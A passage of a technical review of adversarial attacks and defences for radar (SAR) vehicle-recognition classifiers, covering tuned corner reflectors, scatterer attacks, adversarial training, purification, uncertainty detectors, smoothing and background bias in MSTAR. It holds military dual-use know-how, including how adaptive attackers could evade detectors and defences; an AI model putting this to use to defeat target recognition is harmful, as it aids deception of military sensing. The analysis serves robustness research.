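The available comparison of plain and tuned reflectors used a classifier. Ruan and colleagues added a modelled corner reflector to scenes with a T-72 and measured how often the network mislabelled the tank, mostly as a BMP-2. An unmodified reflector succeeded 12.2 percent of the time. Changing its reflection coefficient raised this to 15.6 percent, changing its scattering coefficient to 72.2 percent, and changing its surface roughness to 85.6 percent. Together with the 7.4 percent for randomly placed reflectors in the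 experiments by Lemeire's group, this suggests that optimisation matters a great deal for changing a label. It may matter less for triggering a false detection, where the attacker needs a bright object somewhere and the label is always "ship".

Optimised attacks can also be credited with errors they didn't cause. Attackers apply random transformations to images while optimising a patch, to help it transfer. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, a study of ship photographs, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that heavy transformations of the background can produce false detections by themselves. Limiting the transformations to the area around the target made the patch more effective. A similar check for SAR would compare the number of false ships the detector reports with the attack and with an untuned reflector of equal brightness at the same spot.

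## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

Nearly all the fooling rates so far come from undefended classifiers. A defender can train the network on attacked images, clean each image before classifying it, flag images that look manipulated, or classify many altered copies of an image and choose the most common label. Each approach has stopped at least one attack in a published test, but the attacker knew about the defence in few of these tests.

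An attack computed for the original classifier can fail against a defended one simply because nobody aimed it there. An adaptive attack aims at the whole defended system:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(F_{\text{def}}(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $F_{\text{def}}$ includes the filter, detector or vote as well as the network. If the defence contains a random step, the attacker averages the loss over many draws, as the speckle attacks do. If a step has no useful gradient, such as rounding, he can treat it as if it changed nothing when he computes the gradient, or use a search that needs no gradients.

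### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of images from the training set $D$, the defender runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights $\theta$ (the inner maximum), then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images (the outer minimum). With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. The network also has to give the same label throughout a region around each training image, which is harder than labelling the image alone. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR* that this often requires a wider or deeper network, which takes more computation to run.

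In the usual test, the attacker has the trained weights and uses them to attack the model directly. This makes the test adaptive from the start, but only for the kind of attack the tester runs.

Peng and colleagues trained one AConvNet on PGD examples and another on examples from their own scatterer attack, SMGAA. The table gives the accuracy of the normal network and the two defended ones.

| Test images | Normal training | Trained on PGD | Trained on SMGAA |
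|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 41.9% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 39.3% | 80.8% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

SMGAA training raised robust accuracy by 41.2, 44.9 and 38.2 percentage points against one, two and three scatterers, an average of 41.4. The study's summary gives this gain as "above 40% on average", meaning percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy under three scatterers rose nearly sixfold. Training on PGD examples changed the same three figures by an average of only 1.4 points.

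Perturbation size explains much of this. At a limit of 4/255, PGD can change an 88×88 image by an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.4, and no pixel by more than 1.6 percent of full scale. Three scatterers have an average norm of about 3.6 and can raise a pixel by most of the full range, so they lie far outside the region that PGD training covers.

SMGAA training left the network more vulnerable to PGD than no defence at all, which is harder to explain. Perhaps the network learnt to rely less on isolated bright points and more on fine texture, which a pixel attack can alter easily. Training on both SMGAA and PGD examples might help, but Peng and colleagues report no such test.

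The normal network's accuracies under scatterers equal 100 minus the fooling rates that the group measured on its 1,000 selected images, so those rows probably come from that subset. The clean accuracies must come from the whole test set, because the normal network classified all 1,000 selected images correctly.

SMGAA training takes much less computation than the full attack, using one search of 20 steps per training image instead of 100 searches of up to 90 steps. The trained network still had some resistance to the full attack. When it misclassified an image, its average confidence in the wrong class was 72 to 81 percent, down from 87 to 91 percent.

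An attacker has several options against this network. One is to add a fourth scatterer, since each added scatterer lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points. Another is to make the scatterers brighter, since even a small increase made SMGAA far more effective against undefended networks. The attacker could also use a reflector that darkens part of the vehicle. The training examples include none, because they share SMGAA's simplified physics, in which a scatterer can only brighten the image.

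Adversarial training on one type of attack can leave a model vulnerable to warping attacks as well as scatterer attacks. One warping attack, SRAW, fooled a ResNet trained on PGD examples more than half the time. *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training* applies adversarial training to another task, ship detection.

### ARMOR: robust networks on small chips

A satellite or drone that classifies images on board has little power and memory, so a network enlarged for adversarial training may not fit. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrink the network and design its circuit together. They use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire for one particular network. The procedure has five steps:

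1. Train the network on PGD examples made with ten steps and a limit of 8/255.
2. For each channel (the output of one filter), estimate how much time, memory or arithmetic the chip would save without it, and divide this by a measure of the channel's importance to the network.
3. Remove the channel with the highest ratio, then measure accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Repeat until this accuracy has dropped by more than 5 percent of its starting value.
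4. Train the smaller network for ten more epochs on PGD examples, and store its weights as 8-bit integers.
5. Generate a circuit whose number of processing units matches the channels that remain.

In most cases, the best importance measure was the gradient of the loss with respect to a channel's output, multiplied by that output. This product approximates how much the loss would change if the channel were removed.

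The table gives the results on MSTAR before and after compression. Attn-CNN and Two-Stream are networks designed for radar images. The last two columns give the time per image for the compressed network on an FPGA and on a graphics processor.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Size | FPGA | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6 → 97.5% | 75.7 → 73.8% | 2.0 → 0.54 MB | 0.44 ms | 0.49 ms |
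| AlexNet | 92.3 → 92.4% | 75.4 → 73.1% | 228 → 12.5 MB | 0.22 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Two-Stream | 94.8 → 94.1% | 83.8 → 82.5% | 1.0 → 0.18 MB | 0.29 ms | 0.37 ms |

Compression barely reduces accuracy, with or without an attack. The group reports speed-ups of up to 68 times over a CPU and 6.4 times over a GPU, but these figures compare the compressed network on the FPGA with the uncompressed network on the other processors. With the same compressed network on both, the FPGA is only 1.1 to 1.8 times as fast as the GPU on MSTAR. Its energy advantage is larger, as it uses 6 to 12 millijoules per image and the GPU uses 16 to 32. The group also ran the compressed AlexNet in 0.8 ms on a smaller FPGA that it considers comparable to chips certified for use in space.

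The experiments start from networks that already had adversarial training, so they don't show how much that training reduced accuracy on clean images. Other groups report 96 to 99.7 percent for a normally trained AlexNet on MSTAR, which suggests a drop of at least four percentage points here. In a five-class test on FUSAR-Ship, a dataset of ship images from Gaofen-3, the compressed networks correctly classified only 45 to 53 percent of clean images and 39 to 41 percent under PGD. The group attributes the low accuracy to the difficulty of the dataset, whose classes are badly unbalanced.

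Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under PGD and report no test with scatterers. They use different networks from Peng and colleagues and train them with twice the perturbation limit, so the earlier result isn't conclusive for these networks. But it makes it unlikely that they resist scatterers much better than ordinary ones.

### Cleaning the image first

A filter is the easiest defence to apply, because it needs no retraining. Peng and colleagues filtered attacked images to test the attacks, but their results also show how well filters could work as a defence. The table gives average fooling rates over eight networks for three more of the attacks in that test, with SMGAA for comparison. LAVAN is a patch attack designed for photographs. Resizing shrinks the image to 88×88 pixels, then enlarges it to the network's input size.

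| Attack | Unfiltered | Gaussian filter | Median filter | Resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.3% | 13.9% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| JSMA (AConvNet only) | 71.7% | 48.9% | 11.9% | 71.7% |
| LAVAN patch | 38.9% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| SMGAA, three scatterers | 87.2% | 70.4% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

Simple filters stop most of the tiny pixel changes and even a patch, but they leave most of the scatterers' effect. The two figures that stayed the same under resizing are not evidence about the attacks, because both attacks worked on 88×88 images, which this operation does not change.

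All these attackers computed their perturbations without the filter. A Gaussian filter is a weighted average, so its gradient is easy to compute, and a median filter passes the gradient to whichever pixel it selected. An attacker who includes the filter will choose a smoother pattern that survives it. Peng's speckle-variant attack does something similar by blurring its gradient. An attacker needs an approximate gradient to account for JPEG compression, but SRAW's warps survived compression almost intact without one.

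More elaborate cleaning methods learn what a normal image looks like. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) reports that passing an image once through a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, often blurs real features and so lowers the classifier's accuracy. Its method instead applies the autoencoder adaptively. The tests assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier but none of the defence, which is a weaker test than one where the attacker also knows the defence.

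Generative cleaners replace the image with a similar one from the distribution of clean images. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the currently favoured type, a diffusion model, to remote sensing. The defender first adds Gaussian noise $n$ to the suspect image,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n,$$

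where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from one towards zero as the noise level $t$ rises. A network trained on clean images then removes the noise in small steps. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the removal should restore the vehicle.

Choosing $t$ is difficult because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the vehicle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, found that diffusion models gradually lose information about the image and sometimes change its label. They use the classifier's confidence to steer the process away from the boundary between classes. *NADD* (2026) uses much more noise and adds a correction step that keeps the result close to the input. Its reported accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, is a record 44.23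 percent, so more than half of the attacked photographs still get a wrong label.

Added scatterers should be harder to remove by purification than pixel changes. A scatterer may be as bright as the vehicle's brightest point, so noise strong enough to hide it would also hide the points that identify the vehicle. Clean radar images of vehicles also contain many bright points, so a model trained on them would probably leave an added one in place. Computing demands are a further obstacle. Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, review defences built on generative and other deep networks and conclude that their memory use, running time and training requirements limit real-time use on small devices.

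### Using the scattering structure

Radar-specific defences are designed to base the decision on the vehicle's strong reflections, which tiny pixel changes barely affect. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* combines this idea with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small random code and rebuilds it. The target's strong scattering points guide the extraction of features that describe their arrangement, and a filter discards information irrelevant to the class.

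An attacker who adds pixel noise has to work around the strong points that guide the reconstruction, but one who adds scatterers changes those points. Three extra points could considerably alter the arrangement of the few that describe a vehicle. Testing such a model on SMGAA or OTSA examples would show which effect dominates. If the defender selects strong points with a fixed threshold, the attacker could also place weak scatterers next to existing ones, pushing some points over the threshold and merging others.

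### Raising an alarm

A detector leaves the label alone and warns the operator that the image may be manipulated. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, built one from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. To classify an image, the network draws its weights $T$ times and averages the $T$ sets of class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$. The detector measures how much the draws disagree:

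$$I \approx H\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big) - \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Suppose two draws each give a T-72 and a T-62 equal probability. The entropy $H$ is 0.69 in both terms, so $I = 0$ even though the image is ambiguous. If instead one draw gives the T-72 probability 1 and the other gives the T-62 probability 1, the average is still half and half, but each draw's own entropy is zero, so $I = 0.69$. Draws should often disagree in this way on images unlike any in the training set, as attacked images presumably are.

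The group tested three networks on MSTAR against OTSA, the attack that keeps its scatterers on the vehicle. The networks classified 97 to 98 percent of clean images correctly, but only 38 to 48 percent with one scatterer and 8 to 17 percent with three. The defence therefore depends entirely on the alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the alarm caught 66 to 86 percent of the attacked images, and at 20 percent it caught 81 to 92 percent.

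Attacks are probably rare, so most alarms would be false at these rates. If 10 images in 1,000 are attacked, a 10 percent false alarm rate gives 99 false alarms and 7 to 9 real ones, so an operator would find an attack in about 1 of every 13 alarms checked.

The group set the threshold with 50 clean and 50 attacked images. (The paper says that raising the threshold catches more attacks, but the alarm sounds for values above it, so raising it catches fewer.) The attacked images hardly matter, because the best threshold for a given false alarm rate is the lowest one that stays within that rate, and this depends only on the clean images. A defender could therefore set the threshold without knowing the attack. With only 50 clean images, however, a 10 percent false alarm rate can be set only to within about 4 percentage points.

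The group also shows the operator where the scatterers may be by tracing the output back to the pixels that contributed most and highlighting the top 100. These covered 69 to 94 percent of the scatterers, depending on the network and the number of scatterers. But a vehicle occupies only about 460 pixels of the chip. If a scatterer counts as found when one highlighted pixel falls within the 3×3 block at its peak, 100 pixels placed at random over the vehicle would find almost nine in ten. With ten highlighted pixels, the method found 55 to 74 percent of single scatterers but only 24 to 36 percent when there were three, compared with about 18 percent expected by chance.

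An adaptive attacker could evade the alarm by optimising the scatterers for a confident wrong answer over many draws of the weights. The disagreement $I$ can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because the second term in the formula is never negative, so $I$ must be small when the average strongly favours one class. With 99 percent on a single wrong class, $I$ is at most 0.08, against a possible maximum of 2.3 for ten classes. OTSA as published stops once the network is no longer confident in the true class, so the draws may still disagree about which class replaces it. The group didn't test an attacker who continues past that point.

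*Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* addresses attacks that change the image only near the target. Energy-based detectors generally combine the network's scores into one number, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is low when at least one class has a high score. They flag images with unusually high energy. An attacker would naturally respond by raising the score of the wrong class further, which the Carlini–Wagner attack already does when its margin $\kappa$ is increased.

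Attackers can also use a detector to tune their attacks. Cai, Xing and colleagues do this in *联合误导性与逼真度优化的SAR ATR最优对抗样本生成方法*, a Chinese-language study of the trade-off between deception and visibility. They generate perturbations ranging from faint to strong, run the detection network YOLOv10 on the results to find the point at which it starts to detect them, and use that point to choose the attack strength.

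### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Every defence so far rests on tests, and a better attack may overturn a test. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)=c\big].$$

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A > \tfrac12$, no perturbation smaller than

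$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can change it. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. When the attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, but the old and new clouds overlap. The winning label loses the most votes if its region is a half-space that the shift moves directly away from, and its probability then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $r < R$. The argument holds for any network and any attack of that size, including an adaptive one.

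The radius can be much smaller than real attacks. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, applied randomised smoothing to MSTAR with 100 copies per image. Their best noise level was $\sigma = 0.002$. If all 100 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9 percent sure that $p_A$ is at least 0.93, which gives a radius of 0.003. That is smaller than a change of one grey level to one pixel of an 8-bit image. A change of 0.001 to every pixel of an 88×88 image has a norm of 0.088, about 30 times the radius.

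Randomised smoothing cannot practically certify a label against scatterers. Peng's three scatterers form a perturbation with a norm of 3.58. To certify a label against a perturbation of that size, the defender would need noise about as large as the image's whole brightness range, even if the classifier gave 100,000 noisy copies the same label. Brignac and colleagues do not calculate certificates.

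They could not use more noise because their classifier's accuracy on clean images fell to 29 percent at $\sigma = 0.01$ and to 20 percent at 0.02. Randomised smoothing normally uses a network trained on noisy images, and theirs evidently tolerated noise badly. In tests by Peng and colleagues, white noise of 0.01 left a fooling rate of only 19 percent for Carlini–Wagner examples, so their eight networks must tolerate that much noise on most images. The two groups may also scale their pixels differently. Either way, the baseline for the next method is weak.

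### Smoothing over generated views

Noisy copies of a radar image don't look like anything a radar would record. Brignac and colleagues therefore replace the noise with new viewing directions, and call the result semantic smoothing. The classifier votes on synthetic images of the same vehicle from other angles. They adapted GeNVS, a method designed to generate new views of photographed objects, which works here in four steps:

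1. A network turns the suspect image, together with the azimuth and elevation from which the radar took it, into a three-dimensional grid of features.
2. The defender draws a new azimuth and elevation at random from those in the training data, and the program follows rays through the grid from that direction. A small network converts the features along each ray into a density and a colour-like feature, and adding these up gives a rough feature image.
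3. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the feature image and the new angles, until a radar image remains.
4. The classifier labels this image. After $N$ rounds, the most common label wins.

The generator only has to produce images that resemble real radar images, without reproducing the physics of radar. It is expected to leave out an attacker's changes, because they don't fit what it has learnt about radar images.

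The table gives accuracy on MSTAR for the classifier alone, for randomised smoothing with 100 copies and $\sigma = 0.002$, and for semantic smoothing with one view and with ten.

| Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Semantic, one view | Semantic, ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, limit 0.001 | 57.6% | 64.2% | 84.7% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, limit 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 83.5% | 94.4% |
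| PGD, limit 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 82.9% | 95.5% |
| PGD, limit 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| OTSA, one scatterer | 59.2% | 62.9% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| OTSA, three scatterers | 30.5% | 27.6% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.9% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 91.6% |

Semantic smoothing beats randomised smoothing by 58 points against three OTSA scatterers and by more than 90 against the strongest pixel attacks. Results for two and three SMGAA scatterers are similar to those for one. Randomised smoothing does better on clean images. The gap between the two methods stayed about the same when they used equal numbers of copies.

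The study describes 500 test images, 50 per class, but nearly all the percentages for the two defences correspond to whole numbers out of 550. The undefended classifier's percentages under attack correspond to whole numbers out of 495, which is 90 percent of 550. It therefore seems to have been scored only on images it classified correctly before the attack, while the defences were scored on all of them. This makes the gains from the defences slightly larger than they appear.

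The pixel attacks are much weaker than those in other studies. A limit of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so saving the attacked image as an 8-bit file would undo most of the change. Even the largest limit, 0.005, is a sixth of ARMOR's 8/255. The classifier's accuracy collapses under changes that AConvNet largely withstood in experiments by Peng and colleagues, where FGSM with a limit of 0.0055 fooled AConvNet on 4.9 percent of images.

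With one view, accuracy stays between 82 and 85 percent for every pixel attack, which suggests that the generator does most of the classifying. Because each MSTAR class is a single vehicle, a generator can learn those ten vehicles, roughly identify which one an image shows, and produce a view of it that looks like a training image. Brignac and colleagues don't state whether they kept the test images out of the generator's training set. If some were in it, the generator could partly reproduce them. It is unknown how the generator would handle a vehicle that wasn't in its training set.

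The views' votes aren't independent. If each view were right 85 percent of the time regardless of the others, a vote among five would be right at least 97 percent of the time, and a vote among ten at least 99 percent. The observed figures on clean images are 92.4 percent for five views and 94.7 percent for ten. For some images, most of the views must be wrong together, probably because the first step misreads the vehicle and the mistake carries over to every view.

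An attacker who knows the defence would attack that first step. All ten views come from one grid of features, so a perturbation that makes the grid look like a T-62 would make all ten views look like one too, and the vote for T-62 would be unanimous. The attacks in the study targeted only the classifier, and Brignac and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and the generator's robustness to future work.

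The generator-based defence doesn't certify robustness, and the group doesn't claim that it does. The proof for Gaussian noise works because we know exactly how far the distribution of noisy copies shifts when the image changes. Nobody has such a bound for the generator's output. A tiny change to the input might leave the generated views almost unchanged or turn them into another vehicle, and a certificate would need a limit on that sensitivity.

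The defence takes a lot of computation, since each vote requires a new image from a diffusion model as well as a classification. It also requires the vehicle's orientation relative to the radar. MSTAR includes this angle because the experimenters positioned the vehicles themselves. In operational use, the radar's heading is known but the vehicle's is not, so someone would have to estimate the angle first.

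### What each defence has faced

The table compares the defences. Unless marked otherwise, the figures are accuracies under attack, and a range covers different attack strengths or networks. "Untested" means not tested in the studies described here. The last column shows whether the attacker optimised against the defended system.

| Defence | Pixel attacks | SMGAA or OTSA scatterers | Reflectors for all directions, jammers, switched screens | Adaptive attacker |
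|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD examples (Peng and colleagues) | 86.5% | 10.9–39.3% | untested | yes, presumably |
| Training on SMGAA examples (Peng and colleagues) | 13.4% | 46.3–80.8% | untested | yes, presumably |
| ARMOR | 73.1–82.5% | untested | untested | yes, PGD only |
| Median filter | PGD's fooling rate falls from 53.8 to 7.6% | three scatterers: from 87.2 to 62.7% | untested | no |
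| Bayesian detector (Ye and colleagues) | untested | detects 66–86% at 10% false alarms | untested | no |
| Randomised smoothing (Brignac and colleagues) | 0–64.2% | 23.3–62.9% | untested | no |
| Semantic smoothing, ten views | 94.2–95.8% | 86–93% | untested | no |

These accuracies can't be used to rank the rows, because the pixel limits range from 0.001 to 8/255 and the classifiers differ. Semantic smoothing has the highest accuracies, but it was tested against the smallest pixel changes and not against an attacker who knew about the defence.

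The fourth column, for the attacks closest to something a person could build, is empty. Results for SMGAA and OTSA may not predict how well defences would work against those attacks. Both design new scatterers for each image, and the most effective ones are long structures that are bright only within a degree or two of one direction. A view generator should therefore drop them when it rotates the vehicle. A corner reflector should remain visible over about 90 degrees, and a generator would remove it only because its training data contained no such reflectors. Training on SMGAA examples might carry over better, since a reflector also appears as a bright peak.

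The reflector attack by Lemeire and colleagues would be simple to run against any of these defences, because its genetic search needs only the classifier's outputs. Hiding the gradient with random votes or rounding therefore wouldn't protect a network from it. The search needs 170,000 to 350,000 classifications per vehicle, which would take a few minutes at most on ARMOR's networks. With semantic smoothing and ten views, a diffusion model would have to generate 1.7 to 3.5 million images per vehicle, so a tester would probably have to begin with fewer views or a smaller search.

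## How far do laboratory results apply to radars in use?

Researchers have tested most of these attacks and defences on the MSTAR dataset. The fooling rates they measured apply to a radar in use only if the attacked classifiers resemble ones that would work outside the dataset, and there is good evidence that they don't. The standard test images show the same vehicles on the same ground as the training images, so a network can identify a vehicle partly from the grass around it.

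### How much of the answer comes from the ground

Zhang and colleagues based their claim of "negative robustness" partly on *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues. Belloni's group trained an AlexNet, pretrained on photographs, on MSTAR and reached 98 percent accuracy. They then used the SARBake segmentation to divide each test image into target, shadow and clutter, blacked out one or two of these regions and classified the images again. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, for all ten classes and for three of them.

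| Visible regions | All classes | BTR-70 | ZIL-131 | ZSU-234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 29 | 97 | 4 |
| Target and clutter | 65 | 98 | 74 | 72 |
| Target and shadow | 33 | 5 | 34 | 99 |
| Target only | 34 | 6 | 36 | 99 |
| Shadow only | 16 | 2 | 48 | 4 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 70 | 97 | 4 |

Hiding the ground clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The network recognised 70 percent of the BTR-70 images from the clutter alone, but only 6 percent from the vehicle alone.

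However, the network had never seen black regions in training, which may have affected some of these figures. With only clutter visible, it got 97 percent of the ZIL-131 images right, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may choose this truck whenever it is uncertain. The average for the other nine classes is about 14 percent, not far above chance. Similarly, the 33 percent for images without clutter comes mostly from the ZSU-234 and the D7 bulldozer, which may be the labels the network gives to anything on a black background.

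Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoided this problem by masking the training and test images in the same way. He set the central 96×96 pixels of each 128×128 image to zero and trained a ConvNeXt network on the remaining frame, which was 16 pixels wide. The network classified 73.3 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 98.5 percent when he instead kept only the central 64×64 pixels.

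Shaya measured how much information about the class the ground contains, but a network trained on whole images may not use all of it. Belloni's group measured how such a network responds when part of the image is removed. Their result is closer to what an attacker needs to know, but it is harder to interpret.

Shaya's masks don't separate vehicle and ground cleanly either. A vehicle covers only about 460 pixels, so roughly nine tenths of his 64×64 "target only" square is shadow and nearby grass. The frame around the square may also contain shadow as well as clutter, because a vehicle 3 m tall casts an 11 m shadow at a depression angle of 15 degrees, and the tip could reach the edge of the image.

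Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit among the three regions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The payoff $v$ is the network's score for the true class when only some regions are visible and weak noise fills the rest. With clutter $C$, target $T$ and shadow $S$, the contribution of the clutter is

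$$\phi_C = \tfrac13\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(CT)-v(T)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(CS)-v(S)\big] + \tfrac13\big[v(CTS)-v(TS)\big].$$

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to what was already visible, and the weights average over all orders in which the regions could appear. Across eight networks, the clutter's share was between 27 and 50 percent. For AConvNet, the shares were 36 percent for the clutter, 45 percent for the target and 20 percent for the shadow. The network with the largest clutter share, a small ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, so reliance on clutter does not show up as low accuracy on MSTAR.

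Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the signal-to-clutter ratio,

$$\text{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\bar m_{\text{target}}}{\bar m_{\text{clutter}}},$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean pixel value of a region. This ratio differs from class to class, and the pattern is nearly the same in the training and test images. All the sites are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the plants change how the ground scatters. The group then rescaled the clutter so that every image had a random ratio between 11 and 14 dB. (Raising an image from 8 to 14 dB, for example, means halving its clutter.) The clutter's share fell, but networks with many weights still relied on it, apparently because they had learnt its texture.

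*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper listed by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, disputes the earlier findings and attributes its network's decisions to the target. Heiligers and Huizing had reached the opposite conclusion from Grad-CAM heat maps in 2018. According to Shaya, they found that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Both findings could be right, since Li's eight networks differed by a factor of almost two. But heat maps only indicate where a network is sensitive, and the evidence from hiding or rescaling the ground is more direct.

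Shaya credits Schumacher and Rosenbach with showing in 2004 that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images had the same background clutter. Most of the attack studies came more than fifteen years later and still used the same test.

### What this does to a fooling rate

An accuracy of 99 percent on MSTAR means that a network can recognise ten particular vehicles on the ground where its training images were taken. It is weak evidence that the network would recognise another T-72 in another field. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, cited by Shaya, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent when the researchers swapped the clutter in the test images.

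Fooling rates on unfamiliar ground could be higher or lower than on MSTAR. Suppose the true class leads the runner-up by 5 points in the network's scores, with 3 points from the vehicle and 2 from the familiar ground. An attacker who adds reflectors to the vehicle and cuts the lead by 4 points fails on MSTAR, because the true class still leads by 1. On unfamiliar ground that adds nothing to the score, the lead is only 3 points, so the same reflectors succeed. In this case, testing on MSTAR underestimates the attack, which is what Zhang and colleagues mean by negative robustness.

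An attack that changes the ground has the opposite problem. It can remove the 2 points that come from the grass, but a network trained on many sites would not have given the grass those points. The same might be true of reflectors placed beside the vehicle and of pixel attacks that spread over the whole chip. Neither Lemeire's group nor Peng's has tested its arrangements on a network trained to ignore the background, so the size and direction of the error are unknown.

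Laboratory results probably also overstate how well attacks transfer between networks, since the surrogate and victim networks usually learn the same accidental correlations between vehicles and the ground around them. Peng and colleagues call research in which the attacker has the victim's data "insignificant or misleading".

Most studies also calculate an attack's success rate using only images that the classifier got right before the attack. This matters little when accuracy is 99 percent, but when accuracy is low, the rate leaves out many of the classifier's errors. If an attack fools 80 percent of correctly classified images, accuracy falls from 99 percent to about 20 percent, or from 23 percent to about 5 percent. In the second case, the classifier would have made most of its errors without the attack.

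### Newer vehicles, new scenes and a foundation model

A starting accuracy of 23 percent is realistic when the scene changes. ATRNet-STAR, the largest public set of SAR vehicle images that Shaya knows of, contains 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. Its radar used the X band and the higher Ku band, four polarisations, and depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The dataset's makers report 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and used 97,375.

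He trained ConvNeXt on it and repeated the masking tests. He also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data that users then adapt to their own task). SARATR-X had learnt from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in hidden parts. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | What the network sees | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
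| MSTAR | whole image | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MSTAR | background only | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | whole image | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | background only | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | whole image | 22.8 | 16.8 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | background only | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | square around the vehicle | 30.8 | 26.1 |

In the last three rows, the networks trained on sandstone and bare soil and then classified vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland. Removing the background raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been misleading it. But accuracy was still only 30.8 percent, compared with 94.7 percent for the same kind of input in the training scenes. Some of the remaining loss may come from ground that the mask left in place. The mask keeps a square of 80×80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle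 is 45×45, so about two thirds of a typical "target only" input is still background.

The results for familiar scenes probably look better than they should, because the official split that Shaya used for them randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and 30 percent to testing. He warns against such splits because they put near-identical views in both sets.

SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt when given only the background of familiar scenes, although the two were equally accurate on whole images. Shaya suggests that a model trained to fill in hidden parts of SAR images becomes good at modelling terrain, but he did not test this. SARATR-X's lower accuracy in new scenes is less certain, since the dataset's makers found it more accurate there than ConvNeXt, at 19.5 percent against 16.5 percent.

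Changes in depression angle also greatly reduce accuracy. With 230 training images per class, average accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. In MSTAR's standard test, the training and test angles differ by 2 degrees.

Shaya then imitated an operator whose reference library has gaps. Ten classes had training images only at 15 degrees, and the other thirty had them at both 15 and 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the network recognised 9.0 percent of the images from the incomplete classes, compared with 22.4 percent when no class had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5 percent of the images from the incomplete classes as one of the thirty complete classes. A gap in the library could therefore lead an operator to mistake one vehicle for another even without an attacker.

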